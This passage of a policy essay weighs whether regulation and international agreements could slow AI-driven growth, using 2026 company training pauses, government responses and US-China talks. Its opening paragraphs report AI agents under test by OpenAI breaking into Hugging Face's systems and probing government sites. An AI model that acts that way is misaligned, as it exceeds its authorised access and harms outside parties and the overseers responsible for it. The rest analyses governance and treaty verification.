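Erdil and Besiroglu had written that strict regulation would become more plausible after "large and visible alignment failures", meaning cases where AI systems plainly don't do what people intended. The events of 2026 are a first, small test of that claim. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part.

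The companies responded by pausing some of their training. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it also paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had enough additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

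Anthropic's Dario Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

These pauses show that companies will give up some speed after a fright, at least for a few weeks. But rivalry limits this, because the first company to slow down risks falling behind the others. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

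Restraints on building have been more local. Texas, a popular state for data centres, paused grid approvals for them in 2026. Such a pause delays projects and raises their costs, but developers can build in another state or bring their own generators, as xAI did in Memphis. Shulman's argument about permissive places works well for local restraints like these.

The American government has refused to slow the industry. In late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The agreement he signed with six technology companies that week covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

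A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments could use the talks to negotiate a slower pace, but so far they have announced no limit on either side.

All of this happened before AI had made anyone many times richer or threatened the military balance. Later, the temptation to continue and the fear of the consequences would be much greater, so the mild response in 2026 is only weak evidence of how governments would treat an industrial explosion.

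Erdil and Besiroglu rate regulation among the stronger of the nine objections they consider, with a 10 to 33% chance of blocking explosive growth. They doubt that governments could enforce strict rules worldwide for decades, partly because the computing needed to train an AI to a given level halves every 9 to 16 months, by the estimates they cite. At that rate, a developer could match a training run that the rules forbid today with between 1/180 and 1/10,000 of the computing after ten years.

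That is a good reason to doubt permanent limits on AI training. It matters less for limits on industrial growth, because nobody can hide thousands of new mines, factories and power stations, so governments could see whether others were complying. Erdil and Besiroglu's range therefore seems somewhat low for physical output, provided the great powers want a limit.

### Could rivals agree on a slower pace, and check it?

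Suppose two countries with equal economies agree to grow by no more than 10% a year, and one secretly grows by 30%. After two years its economy is 40% larger than the other's, and after four years it is nearly twice as large. Inspectors would have time to notice, and the other country would have time to react. If the cheating country instead doubled its economy every year, its economy would be about 80% larger than the other's after one year. An agreement is therefore much easier to enforce before growth becomes very fast.

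It would also be easier to negotiate by then. The first Soviet-American agreement to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, and an economy that doubled every year would grow almost sixfold in that time. For this reason, Shulman wants governments to set up ways to track AI chips years before they need them.

The talks between the United States and China could provide early evidence of whether the two governments can trust each other to slow down, but they will provide little if the governments only exchange reports of incidents. Counting each other's advanced chips, or letting inspectors into their largest data centres, would be a better test, even if the limits being checked were too loose to slow either country down. If that worked for several years, and both sides then accepted a limit that significantly slowed their growth, Shulman's argument from military rivalry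 would look much weaker. If either side refused inspection, or broke the limit as soon as it fell behind, the need for permission to build would probably not hold growth back for long.
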